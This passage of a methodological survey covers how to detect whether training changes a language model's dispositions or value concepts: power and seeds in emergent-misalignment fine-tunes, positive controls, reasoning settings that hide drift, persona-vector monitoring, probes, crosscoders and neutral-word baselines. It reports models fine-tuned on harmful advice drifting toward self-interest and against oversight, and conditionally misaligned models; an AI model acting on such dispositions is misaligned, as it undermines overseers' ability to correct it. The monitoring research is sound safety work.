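| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice and correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice and correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
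| Llama: correct advice and unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Across the comparisons Kaplan lists, the minimum detectable change for self-interest and oversight ranges from about 3 to 11 points. Precision depends on how varied the answers are. Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers vary little, whereas Llama gives it to about 63%. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point change in self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. A better classifier would hardly help, because the classifier contributed at most 16% of the variability.

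When a test finds no significant change, the analyst still needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice and tested with reasoning on, the estimated drift was −1.2 points (interval −2.9 to +0.9), so the bound is 2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the estimated drift from the unmodified model was −2.2 points (interval −8.6 to +4.2), so the bound is 8.6 points. Neither drift was significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a change of 5 points. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method uses two tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each with a 5% risk of error.

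An analyst who chooses the acceptable range after seeing the interval can always make the range wide enough to contain it. In the earlier paper, Kaplan set the range in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. In the drift study, Kaplan used 5 percentage points as a guide but didn't set it as a formal limit before the measurements. The bound of 2.9 points for Qwen also leaves out the differences between servers.

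One result was probably a false negative. At 25% harmful advice with reasoning off, self-interest drifted by −4.7 points, which wasn't significant, but the drift grew steadily at higher shares of harmful advice. With a minimum detectable change of 8 points, the test would detect a true drift of 4.7 points only about 38% of the time.

A small test can produce the opposite error. Xu and colleagues first tested refusals with only ten prompts, and self-training appeared to lower the refusal rate by 10 points. The effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three replicates then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the −11.5-point change was significant. They concluded that any change was smaller than about 11 points, but did not claim there was none.

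### Repeating the training run

Intervals based on questions and answers apply only to one trained model. Another run on the same data may give a different result if it uses a different seed for the added parameters' starting weights and the order of the examples.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training datasets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. Much of the variation came from logic questions. With a different seed, the share of true statements that one model labelled "true" fell from 85% to 17%, because it answered "unknown" instead. A seed could similarly change how readily a model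 answers "fair".

Other properties didn't depend on the seed. For example, all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. Variation between runs on one measure therefore can't serve as the noise floor for another.

For a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two training methods at the 5% level, the number of runs needed for each method is about

n = 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points, so they would have needed 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to confirm one of 3.2. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so these numbers are rough too.

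Suppose σ is 4 points for the share of "fair" answers. With one real run and one matched run, the standard error of their difference is at least 5.7 points and the minimum detectable change is about 16 points, however many questions the models answer. Five runs of each would lower the minimum detectable change to about 7 points.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, show that a conclusion can depend on the seed. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on matched secure code, with two seeds, and scored how the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings. The insecure version was significantly more misaligned with both seeds in two models, and with only one seed in three others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which wasn't significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. A study with only one seed could have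 reported either result. The seeds may not have had different effects, since two noisy estimates of the same gap can easily fall on either side of the significance threshold.

Xu and colleagues found similar instability in self-training, the kind of loop in the "fairness" example. When they kept the solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time when they instead kept the solutions that matched the known correct answer.

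Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes. On self-interest, the drift was −1.2 and −2.3 points for Qwen at 75% harmful advice, −12.1 and −12.4 for Qwen at 100%, and −30.6 and −25.3 for Llama at 100%. The pairs agree within their intervals, but the other shares of harmful advice have only one run each. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has the same gap in its error estimates because repeating all 104 combinations in its experiments would have taken much more computing time.

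### Doses as positive controls

A null test shows that a method reads zero when nothing has changed, but a method that always read zero would pass it. A positive control is a change of known size that the researcher introduces on purpose to check that the method can find it. Kaplan made a series of them by replacing a growing share of the correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions, while keeping the training set at 6,000 examples. The table shows the drift in self-interest from the correct-advice reference:

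| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The series shows the dose at which detection begins and whether the reading increases with the dose, as it does for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. A single harmful fine-tune would have shown only that the method can detect a large change.

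Kaplan chose the self-interest questions after a preliminary run on seven kinds of disposition. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but the self-interest score fell by about 18. When Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions, the drop was 12. Results picked because they are large usually shrink like this when measured again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also concludes that a single misalignment rate hides which behaviours change. Similarly, an average over twenty value words could hide a shift in "fairness".

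The share of harmful data is an imperfect measure of dose. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the harmful data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to 20%. Kaplan's doses all come from one random ordering of the questions, and each larger dose contains the smaller ones, so another ordering could give a somewhat different curve. Random selections should differ less from each other than selections chosen for their effects.

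A positive control also has to run under the same conditions as the real comparison. In the quality study, Kaplan included two ways of speeding up a model whose quality losses were known from earlier measurements. The method detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted. The new run used random sampling instead of greedy decoding and added harder problems.

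Xu and colleagues used training on a stronger model's solutions as their positive control. Among 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, this training significantly improved 8 to 11 in each of three runs, compared with 0 to 2 for self-training and none for the untrained copy. The test can therefore find gains on these problems, so a complete inability to detect them doesn't explain why it found so few after self-training.

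In the "fairness" example, the analyst could fine-tune a model on judgements about pay, applying the proportional standard in 25%, 50% or 75% of the cases and the equal standard in the rest. If the method measured no change even at 75%, its failure to find a shift at round 5 would be little evidence that no shift had occurred.

### Reasoning on and off

The reasoning setting can hide a real change. At 75% harmful advice, Kaplan's Qwen model drifted by about 1 point on self-interest with reasoning on and by 30 points with it off.

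Changing the reasoning setting between tests can also look like a change in the model. The unmodified Qwen gave the aligned answer to 95.6% of the self-interest questions with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. This gap of nearly 13 points is slightly larger than the drift that fully harmful training caused with reasoning on. An analyst who tested round 0 with reasoning and round 5 without it could report substantial drift in a model that had never been retrained.

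Even brief reasoning greatly reduced the drift. At 75% harmful advice, the drift fell from 21 points without reasoning to 5 when Kaplan allowed up to 256 tokens of reasoning, although the model usually reached that cap before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, but this reduction is less certain. The same fine-tuned model had drifted by 30 points without reasoning in the main experiment. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size varied noticeably between experiments.

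Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the model's original safety training. It also pushes every version of the model towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences, though this alone can't account for a drift of 30 points.

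The effect of the reasoning setting differs between models, so there is no standard correction for it. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model and a very large one, but safer in mid-sized models. In *SIGMA* (2026), which trained models to reason about safety, switching reasoning off worsened results on two or three of four tests. The trained models still did better than the original model without reasoning, so the measured benefit of training depended on the setting but didn't disappear.

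The choice of prompts can also hide a real change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of harmful fish recipes and harmless recipes without fish, with the harmful ones making up 10% to 30% of the total. None of the models gave misaligned answers to general questions. Misaligned answers appeared when the prompts contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and they became more common as the harmful share grew. Testing every checkpoint on the same general questions would have missed this change.

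Long reasoning also makes unfinished answers more common, and how a study handles them can affect its result. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but after fine-tuning on correct advice it did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again, which may have hidden some drift, because the longest reasoning seemed to show more of it. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model trained on a stronger model's solutions copied their long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. When these unfinished answers were scored as they stood, the most effective training appeared to do the most damage.

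### From dispositions to word meanings

Kaplan and Bhatia et al. both trained small models, with 3 to 9 billion weights. Kaplan used one training set size and two topics, medical and financial advice. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models.

Neither study measures what a model means by a word, since refusals and stances can change while the concept behind them stays the same. The designs would transfer to value concepts if the questions asked the model to apply a word to particular cases, but researchers would have to measure the noise levels again. A minimum detectable change of 3 points for questions about self-interest is a poor guide to the precision of a test on "fairness", where the model may be much less certain of its answers.

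## Reading change from a model's internals

Kaplan's Qwen model gave nearly normal answers with its reasoning on, but its activations kept shifting. Cases like this are a reason to look for changed concepts in the activations. Some researchers choose a concept in advance, find the direction in activation space that represents it, and track movement along that direction. Others learn a dictionary of features from two models and look for features that only one model uses. Both methods can report a change in a concept that hasn't changed.

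### Tracking movement along a direction

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference between averages, like Yu and colleagues' direction for fairness. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the averages come from answers the model writes when told to show a trait or not to show it.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built similar directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They computed each direction d once, before fine-tuning, and scaled it to length 1. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the new checkpoint k and compared its average activations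 h⁽ᵏ⁾ with those of the original model:

Δs = h⁽ᵏ⁾ · d − h⁽⁰⁾ · d

If d is (0.6, 0.8) and the average moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1), the reading rises from 2.0 to 2.6. A move from (2, 1) to (2, 1.75) would give the same rise, so the reading alone doesn't show what changed.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on harmful and harmless data. They trained a program to predict each checkpoint's rate of misaligned answers from its seven readings, and called a checkpoint dangerous if this rate was above 6%. On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the program missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A similar program that used only a persona vector for "evil" wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones.

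The traits also overlap. The cosines between desirable and undesirable traits ranged from −0.20 to −0.45, so a model that moves one unit towards power-seeking will also appear to move 0.20 to 0.45 units away from harmlessness. Nghiem and colleagues therefore advise reading the seven traits together. Their low error rates depend on having checkpoints with known rates of misalignment to learn from. An analyst studying "fairness" would need checkpoints in which that concept is known to have changed.

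### When activations need aligning

Comparing two lists of activations entry by entry makes sense only if they use the same coordinates. Activations from networks trained separately from scratch don't, so the analyst has to align them first, and alignment adds noise, as it does with word embeddings. Checkpoints of one model can usually be compared directly because each starts from the weights of the last, though training can still rotate or shift the whole space.

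This matters for probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. A linear probe computes w · x + b and gives one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that at round 0 the activations for unfair cases centre on (1, 0) and those for fair cases on (−1, 0), and that the probe uses only the first number. If training rotates everything by 60 degrees, the centres move to (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They are still 2 apart, but the gap in the first number has halved, so the old probe will make more mistakes. A new probe trained on the rotated activations would do as well as the old one did at round 0. If the later layers have adjusted to the rotation, the model may use the distinction exactly as before.

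A shift can cause a different error. If training adds 1.5 to the first number in every case, the centres move to 2.5 and 0.5. The old probe now classifies almost everything as unfair, although the gap between the groups has not changed.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's output. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The analyst's cosine distance of 0.16 in the "fairness" example would be a rotation of about 33 degrees. The probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, started between 0.88 and 0.93 and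 changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

A probe responds only to movement along its weights w, so changes in other directions don't affect its output. If the classes were equal round clouds and rotation were the only problem, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the available separation after a rotation of θ. This predicts 82% to 86% for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

The number of prompts above the probe's threshold was less stable. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. They ranked these prompts below toxic ones about as well in both, so scores had probably risen for both kinds of prompt. An analyst who counted flagged prompts could have reported that training had broadened the model's concept of harm.

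The comparison also depends on how activations are scaled. Without rescaling, the cosine between the old and new directions in one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across overlapping subsets of the prompts, because a few very large activations dominated it. Tsatsos avoided this by dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

Two studies of image models support testing whether a probe still works instead of relying on the angle. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applied probes for an animal's sex and age across models before and after fine-tuning, and the probes worked well in most layers but less well near the output. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), old probes lost accuracy after further training, but a linear translation between the two sets of activations restored most of it, which means that most of the information was still present in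 different coordinates.

An analyst should fit such a translation on texts unrelated to the concept. A general linear map between two lists of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million adjustable values, so fitting it to the fairness cases themselves can hide a real change in "fairness."

An accurate probe may also be detecting something simpler than the concept. On prompts designed to use alarming words in both classes, a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the probes. On prompts from another source, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the Llama probe only 0.67. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that enough random features can also support an accurate probe, so probe accuracy should be compared with a random baseline.

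### Features that only look new

Dictionary methods don't require choosing a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. For each text x, it computes one strength fⱼ(x) per feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

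base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ

chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ

If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the base model, that model seems not to use the feature. Researchers had suggested that chat training created such features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them were already in the base model.

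A standard crosscoder is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖), which keeps few features active. This penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a weak but real direction. In a simplified case, suppose a concept has strength c in a model and the crosscoder rebuilds an amount x of it, with a loss of (c − x)² + 0.8x. The loss is lowest when x = c − 0.4, or zero if c is below 0.4. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model therefore gets lengths of 0.6 and 0, and appears to exist only in the chat model.

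In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept is active at strength 2 and its direction has length 1 in both models. One shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and two separate features have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. If the models use the concept in partly different texts, splitting also takes fewer features. It needs only one for each model, whereas keeping a shared feature takes three, one for the texts in common and one for each model's remaining texts.

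To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly new feature's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

βᵇᵃˢᵉ = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ(x)‖²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. They identify the cause of a false positive by repeating the calculation on different parts of the base activations. After shrinkage, the concept remains in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, whereas after decoupling it appears in the part that other features rebuilt.

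The researchers also trained crosscoders with a method called BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of texts, about 100 per text in the main experiment. A split concept uses two of these places where a shared feature would use one, so splitting is no longer free. The table counts a "new" feature as false if its ratio is above 0.6:

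| Comparison | Standard: new features | Standard: false | BatchTopK: new features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma chat model, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | none |
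| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | none |

The comparisons in the last two rows are the most similar to an update between training rounds, and nearly every feature the standard method identified as new in them was a false positive. BatchTopK found no new features in these comparisons, so its false positive rate in such cases is unknown.

Besides flagging features more conservatively, BatchTopK found more with low ratios. Among the 3,176 features from each Gemma crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model, 301 from BatchTopK had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from the standard method. The researchers also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Early in the answers, adding the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to chat reduced the difference from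 the chat model's output by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the half that looked most specific did no better than the other half.

A feature correctly labelled chat-only may still not be a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. They found 109 pairs of nearly identical directions, each with one direction labelled base-only and the other chat-only. In about 60% of these pairs, the two directions were active mainly in different texts. If the base model used the concept of fairness for sport and the chat model used it for pay, the same concept could appear as one lost feature and one new one.

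### Dictionaries that differ by seed

It would not work to instead train one dictionary on round 0 and another on round 5, then look for features without a partner. Paulo and Belrose (2025) show why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because the features come out in arbitrary order, they paired them one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine was at least 0.7 both for the vectors that detect the feature and for those that rebuild it.

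Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on the same Llama 3 8B model, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Someone comparing the two Llama dictionaries could therefore conclude that 70% of the model's concepts had been replaced, even though the model had not changed.

Features can be meaningful and still depend on the seed, so reading their descriptions doesn't solve the problem. One feature with no real counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy.

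Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a larger test, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average. Part of the difference may come from dictionary size, because Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries.

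Most features in the GPT-2 test reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable features mattered less for predicting text and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Together, these features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide the same region in different ways. An analyst can reduce false positives by comparing whole regions, or by comparing only features that recur across several seeds.

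### One concept over repeated rounds

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tracked a concept over rounds of conversation instead of rounds of training. They asked Zephyr-7B to complete a sentence without toxic language, then repeatedly asked for a less toxic version. The weights never changed, but each new prompt contained all the earlier requests and answers.

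The researchers trained a classifier on labelled online comments and used its weights as a direction for toxicity. They measured the similarity between this direction and the model's activations in every layer, then took the average. This average levelled off after several rounds. They concluded that the instructions activate moral concepts, which then stabilise and make the answers stabilise too.

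The controls were prompts without self-correction instructions and prompts that asked for more toxic text, either in every round or only in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Requests for toxic text pushed the toxicity reading above the baseline, and did so immediately when they interrupted a series of moral requests. The later moral and immoral requests are almost equally long and differ mainly in whether they ask for "less toxic" or "much more toxic" text, so length and repetition can't explain why the readings diverged.

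Longer prompts could explain why the readings levelled off. If a reading were an average over the whole conversation, with a value of 1 for the original question and 0 for each later round, it would be 1/(t + 1) after t rounds, or 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14 for the first six. Each round after that would lower it by less than 0.02. The curve would flatten because each new round is a smaller share of the prompt, regardless of what the instructions contain. Real activations aren't simple averages, but the same dilution could affect them.

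The prompt's content can also cause false positives. When a model is asked for toxic text, its toxic answers become part of the next prompt, and a toxicity probe will probably respond to those words even if the instruction has no further effect on the model. Averaging over layers also makes the reading harder to interpret, because one fixed direction may represent toxicity in some layers and something else in others. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared concept directions at the start and end of the layers in which they form and found an average cosine of only 0.285.

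The researchers also used the change in the toxicity reading between two rounds to predict whether the model's uncertainty had fallen, and were right 83% of the time. But uncertainty generally fell over the rounds. If the readings also show which round came later, a program could get many of these predictions right from the order alone.

The study lacks three controls that would help separate these explanations. It doesn't include a neutral request of the same length, such as one for another completion in the same style. It also doesn't replay the same answers with different instructions or measure an unrelated direction in the same conversations.

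Other evidence suggests that a conversation's length alone often has little effect, but its content can have a large one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which the model appeared to claim spiritual powers. On questions about that topic, the probe came to rate false answers as more factual than true ones. Its readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A long science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun also changed the probe's readings very little.

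A direction for ethics also reversed after the user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. If an analyst read the "fairness" direction in an empty conversation at round 0 and after a role-play at round 5, it could appear reversed even though the model had not changed.

### Controls for an internal reading

Running the same prompts through one checkpoint twice is a weak null test for activations, because the process involves no sampling and the two readings will be almost identical. A stronger test is to build the direction twice from different prompts. When Nghiem and colleagues reworded their prompts or used fewer of them, the main axis of drift across the seven traits rotated by up to about 24 degrees.

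Random directions show how much movement to expect along a direction with no meaning, but this baseline is easy to exceed. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a given shift and a random direction is typically only about 0.016. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and concept directions tend to be among the high-variance directions.

Neutral concepts are therefore a stricter control. Tsatsos built 38 directions in the same way as the safety direction, using labels such as whether a prompt was long or began with "How". In the reasoning models, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven traits with neutral ones such as formality and humour. Their program missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints with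 the original traits, 37% with the neutral traits and 44% with random directions. The original traits contained extra information, but the neutral traits had still moved enough to reveal most of the dangerous checkpoints.

Results can depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary, as well as the seed used for the fine-tune. An analyst using a crosscoder should therefore retrain it with a second seed and check that the supposedly new feature appears again.

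Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions as a matched comparison. The harmless training moved Llama 72% and Qwen 65% as far as the dangerous training did, but produced almost no misaligned answers. Kaplan similarly found that benign training moved a trait reading further than the harmful content added afterwards. The combination of all seven traits was more specific than the total distance, and wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints in this test.

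The effect of harmless training varies. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), as a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher whose system prompt gave it a trait, the student's activations moved steadily towards the teacher's trait direction. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity to that direction stayed at about 0.1.

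Suppose the "fairness" direction rotates by 33 degrees between rounds 0 and 5. If the directions for twenty neutral concepts rotate by 28 to 36 degrees, the change in "fairness" is not unusual. If they rotate by only 10 to 15 degrees, the change is specific to "fairness". But if "fairness" also rotates by 32 degrees in a matched run without the developer's filter, the filter probably didn't cause the change. Even a rotation that passes both tests would need supporting evidence from the model's answers, because a probe can keep working after a rotation of that size.

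## Which baselines a claimed shift in a value concept must beat

An analyst who claims that training has changed a model's concept of fairness must show that the outputs differ by more than chance, that the difference is larger for "fairness" than for words in general, that it doesn't depend on one prompt or server, and that something in the training caused it. No single comparison tests all four. The table lists eight baselines, starting with those that need only more outputs and ending with those that usually need new training runs.

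| Baseline | Holds fixed | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one checkpoint | Weights, prompts, configuration | Chance in sampling | Any other difference between the rounds |
| Outputs shuffled between rounds | The pooled texts and the number of uses per round | Chance, given the variety of both rounds' texts | Whether topic, style or meaning differs |
| Neutral words matched for frequency and number of senses | Both checkpoints and all their outputs | The frequency effect, and movement that words in general share | Topic changes that affect only the value word |
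| Equivalent prompts and formats | What the question asks | Effects of one wording or layout | General habits, such as saying "yes" more often |
| A repeated run on another server | Weights and prompts | Hardware and software effects | Whether the training caused the change |
| A second training seed | Training data and settings | An unusual training run | Whether any further training would do the same |
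| A matched fine-tune | Everything in training except the suspected ingredient | Effects of training as such | Differences that the matching missed |
| An injected shift of known size | The measuring procedure | A method too weak to find such a shift | Kinds of change unlike the injected one |

An injected shift shows what size of change the method can detect, which matters most when the analyst finds nothing. It is not a threshold that a claimed shift must beat.

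### Why resampling and shuffling differ

Two samples from round 0 contain only the noise of round 0. Shuffled batches mix the rounds, so any real change between them adds to the spread within each batch. If both rounds supply the same number of uses, the total variance of the pooled uses is

tr(Σ_pooled) = ½ [tr(Σ₀) + tr(Σ₅)] + ¼ ‖μ₀ − μ₅‖²

The last term comes from the change itself. In the earlier example with a total variance of 0.6, two samples of 50 uses from one checkpoint are 0.029 apart on average. Shuffled batches are 0.030 apart on average if the true distance between the rounds is 0.05, and 0.045 apart if it is 0.5.

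The widening is therefore slight for small shifts, and large shifts easily exceed it. A big gap between the two baselines usually has another cause, such as round 5 being much more varied than round 0. The analyst should resample both checkpoints because two samples from round 0 alone would understate the noise in that case.

The size of the units also matters. For *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about every six hours in April and May 2026. The cosine distance between the word counts of consecutive samples averaged 0.008. When Kopteva shuffled the order of the samples, the average rose to 0.016, because the shuffle often put April samples next to May samples. The shuffled average is a sound baseline for testing whether samples close in time resemble each other, but it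 would be far too high as an estimate of noise.

Even a very small p-value from shuffling the time order doesn't show what caused a trend. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) found that language was becoming more alike in 23 of 42 communities of agents. In 22 of these, the trend was stronger than random reorderings in time could explain (p < 0.001). But when the paper looked only at agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, none of the converging communities showed a significant trend. The convergence therefore came mainly from changing membership, though a weak trend would also be harder to detect in the smaller group.

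### Choosing neutral words

Fine-tuning can move the embeddings of many words at once, so a claimed shift in "fairness" must exceed the shift in neutral words between the same two checkpoints. The neutral words should have about as many senses as "fairness" and a similar frequency in both rounds, not just in round 0, so that their noise floors are comparable.

Control words for "fairness" might include "accuracy" and "patience". "Equality" and "justice" would be poor choices because they could change along with "fairness" and hide the shift. Neutral words make a stricter control if they come from the same answers as "fairness", because a change of topic from sport to pay would then affect their contexts too.

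The number of neutral words limits how small the p-value can be. If "fairness" moves further than all k neutral words, the p-value is 1/(k + 1), so an analyst needs at least 19 neutral words to reach 0.05. An analyst who tests twenty value words with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure may need the smallest p-value to be 0.0025 or lower, which requires at least 399 neutral words.

A second distance measure is a useful check, because two methods can give similar results for words in general but different results for particular words. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with human forums. It limited the vocabulary to 8,617 words because a larger one inflates measured drift. Using a relative of Word2vec, it found an average weekly drift of 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit. Moltbook also had a higher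 shuffled baseline, so part of this gap is probably noise.

A model trained to compare word senses gave a smaller gap, 0.093 against 0.081, for the 500 words that had drifted most on each platform. Within each platform, the two methods' rankings of these words correlated at only about 0.10. Restricting the comparison to high-drift words tends to lower the correlation, but a claim about one word needs stronger agreement than 0.10.

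### A worked decision

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the analyst repeats the "fairness" study with the same prompts in both rounds and equal numbers of uses, and gets these results:

| Comparison | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| "Fairness" at rounds 0 and 5 | 0.070 |
| 95th percentile for two samples from one checkpoint | 0.058 |
| 95th percentile for shuffled rounds | 0.060 |
| 95th percentile for matched neutral words at rounds 0 and 5 | 0.085 |

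The observed distance is above both thresholds for chance, so the model has changed. But it is below the threshold for neutral words, which means that more than 5% of them moved further than "fairness" did. The analyst can report that training changed how the model uses words, including "fairness", but not that it affected "fairness" more than ordinary words. It would also be wrong to report that the concept stayed the same, because a change can be real without being larger than the general movement.

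Now suppose that the 95th percentile for neutral words is 0.064 and every other figure stays the same. Fewer than 5% of the neutral words moved as far as "fairness", so the claim that it moved unusually far stands. The two cases differ only in how far the neutral words moved.

The surviving claim is still about the contexts in which the concept appears, so a change of topic could explain it. To show that the meaning changed, the analyst would have to compare the rounds within each topic or ask both checkpoints to judge the same cases.

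### Prompts and servers

Some differences between versions survive large changes to the prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same papers by different versions of the same model lines. When the prompt gave an acceptance rate of about 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Replacing the usual system prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% and left Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged.

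Changing the wording moved no model's acceptance rate by more than 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. Wording therefore can't explain the whole gap, although it strongly affects the gap's size. We can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the newer version has a different concept of a good paper or applies the same concept with a higher threshold.

An analyst who has a model's weights can easily test how the server affects its outputs. With a commercial service, a repeated run may reach a different model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, distinguishes between a provider changing how it delivers a model and replacing the model under the same name. Outputs may look different in both cases, but only replacement involves new weights.

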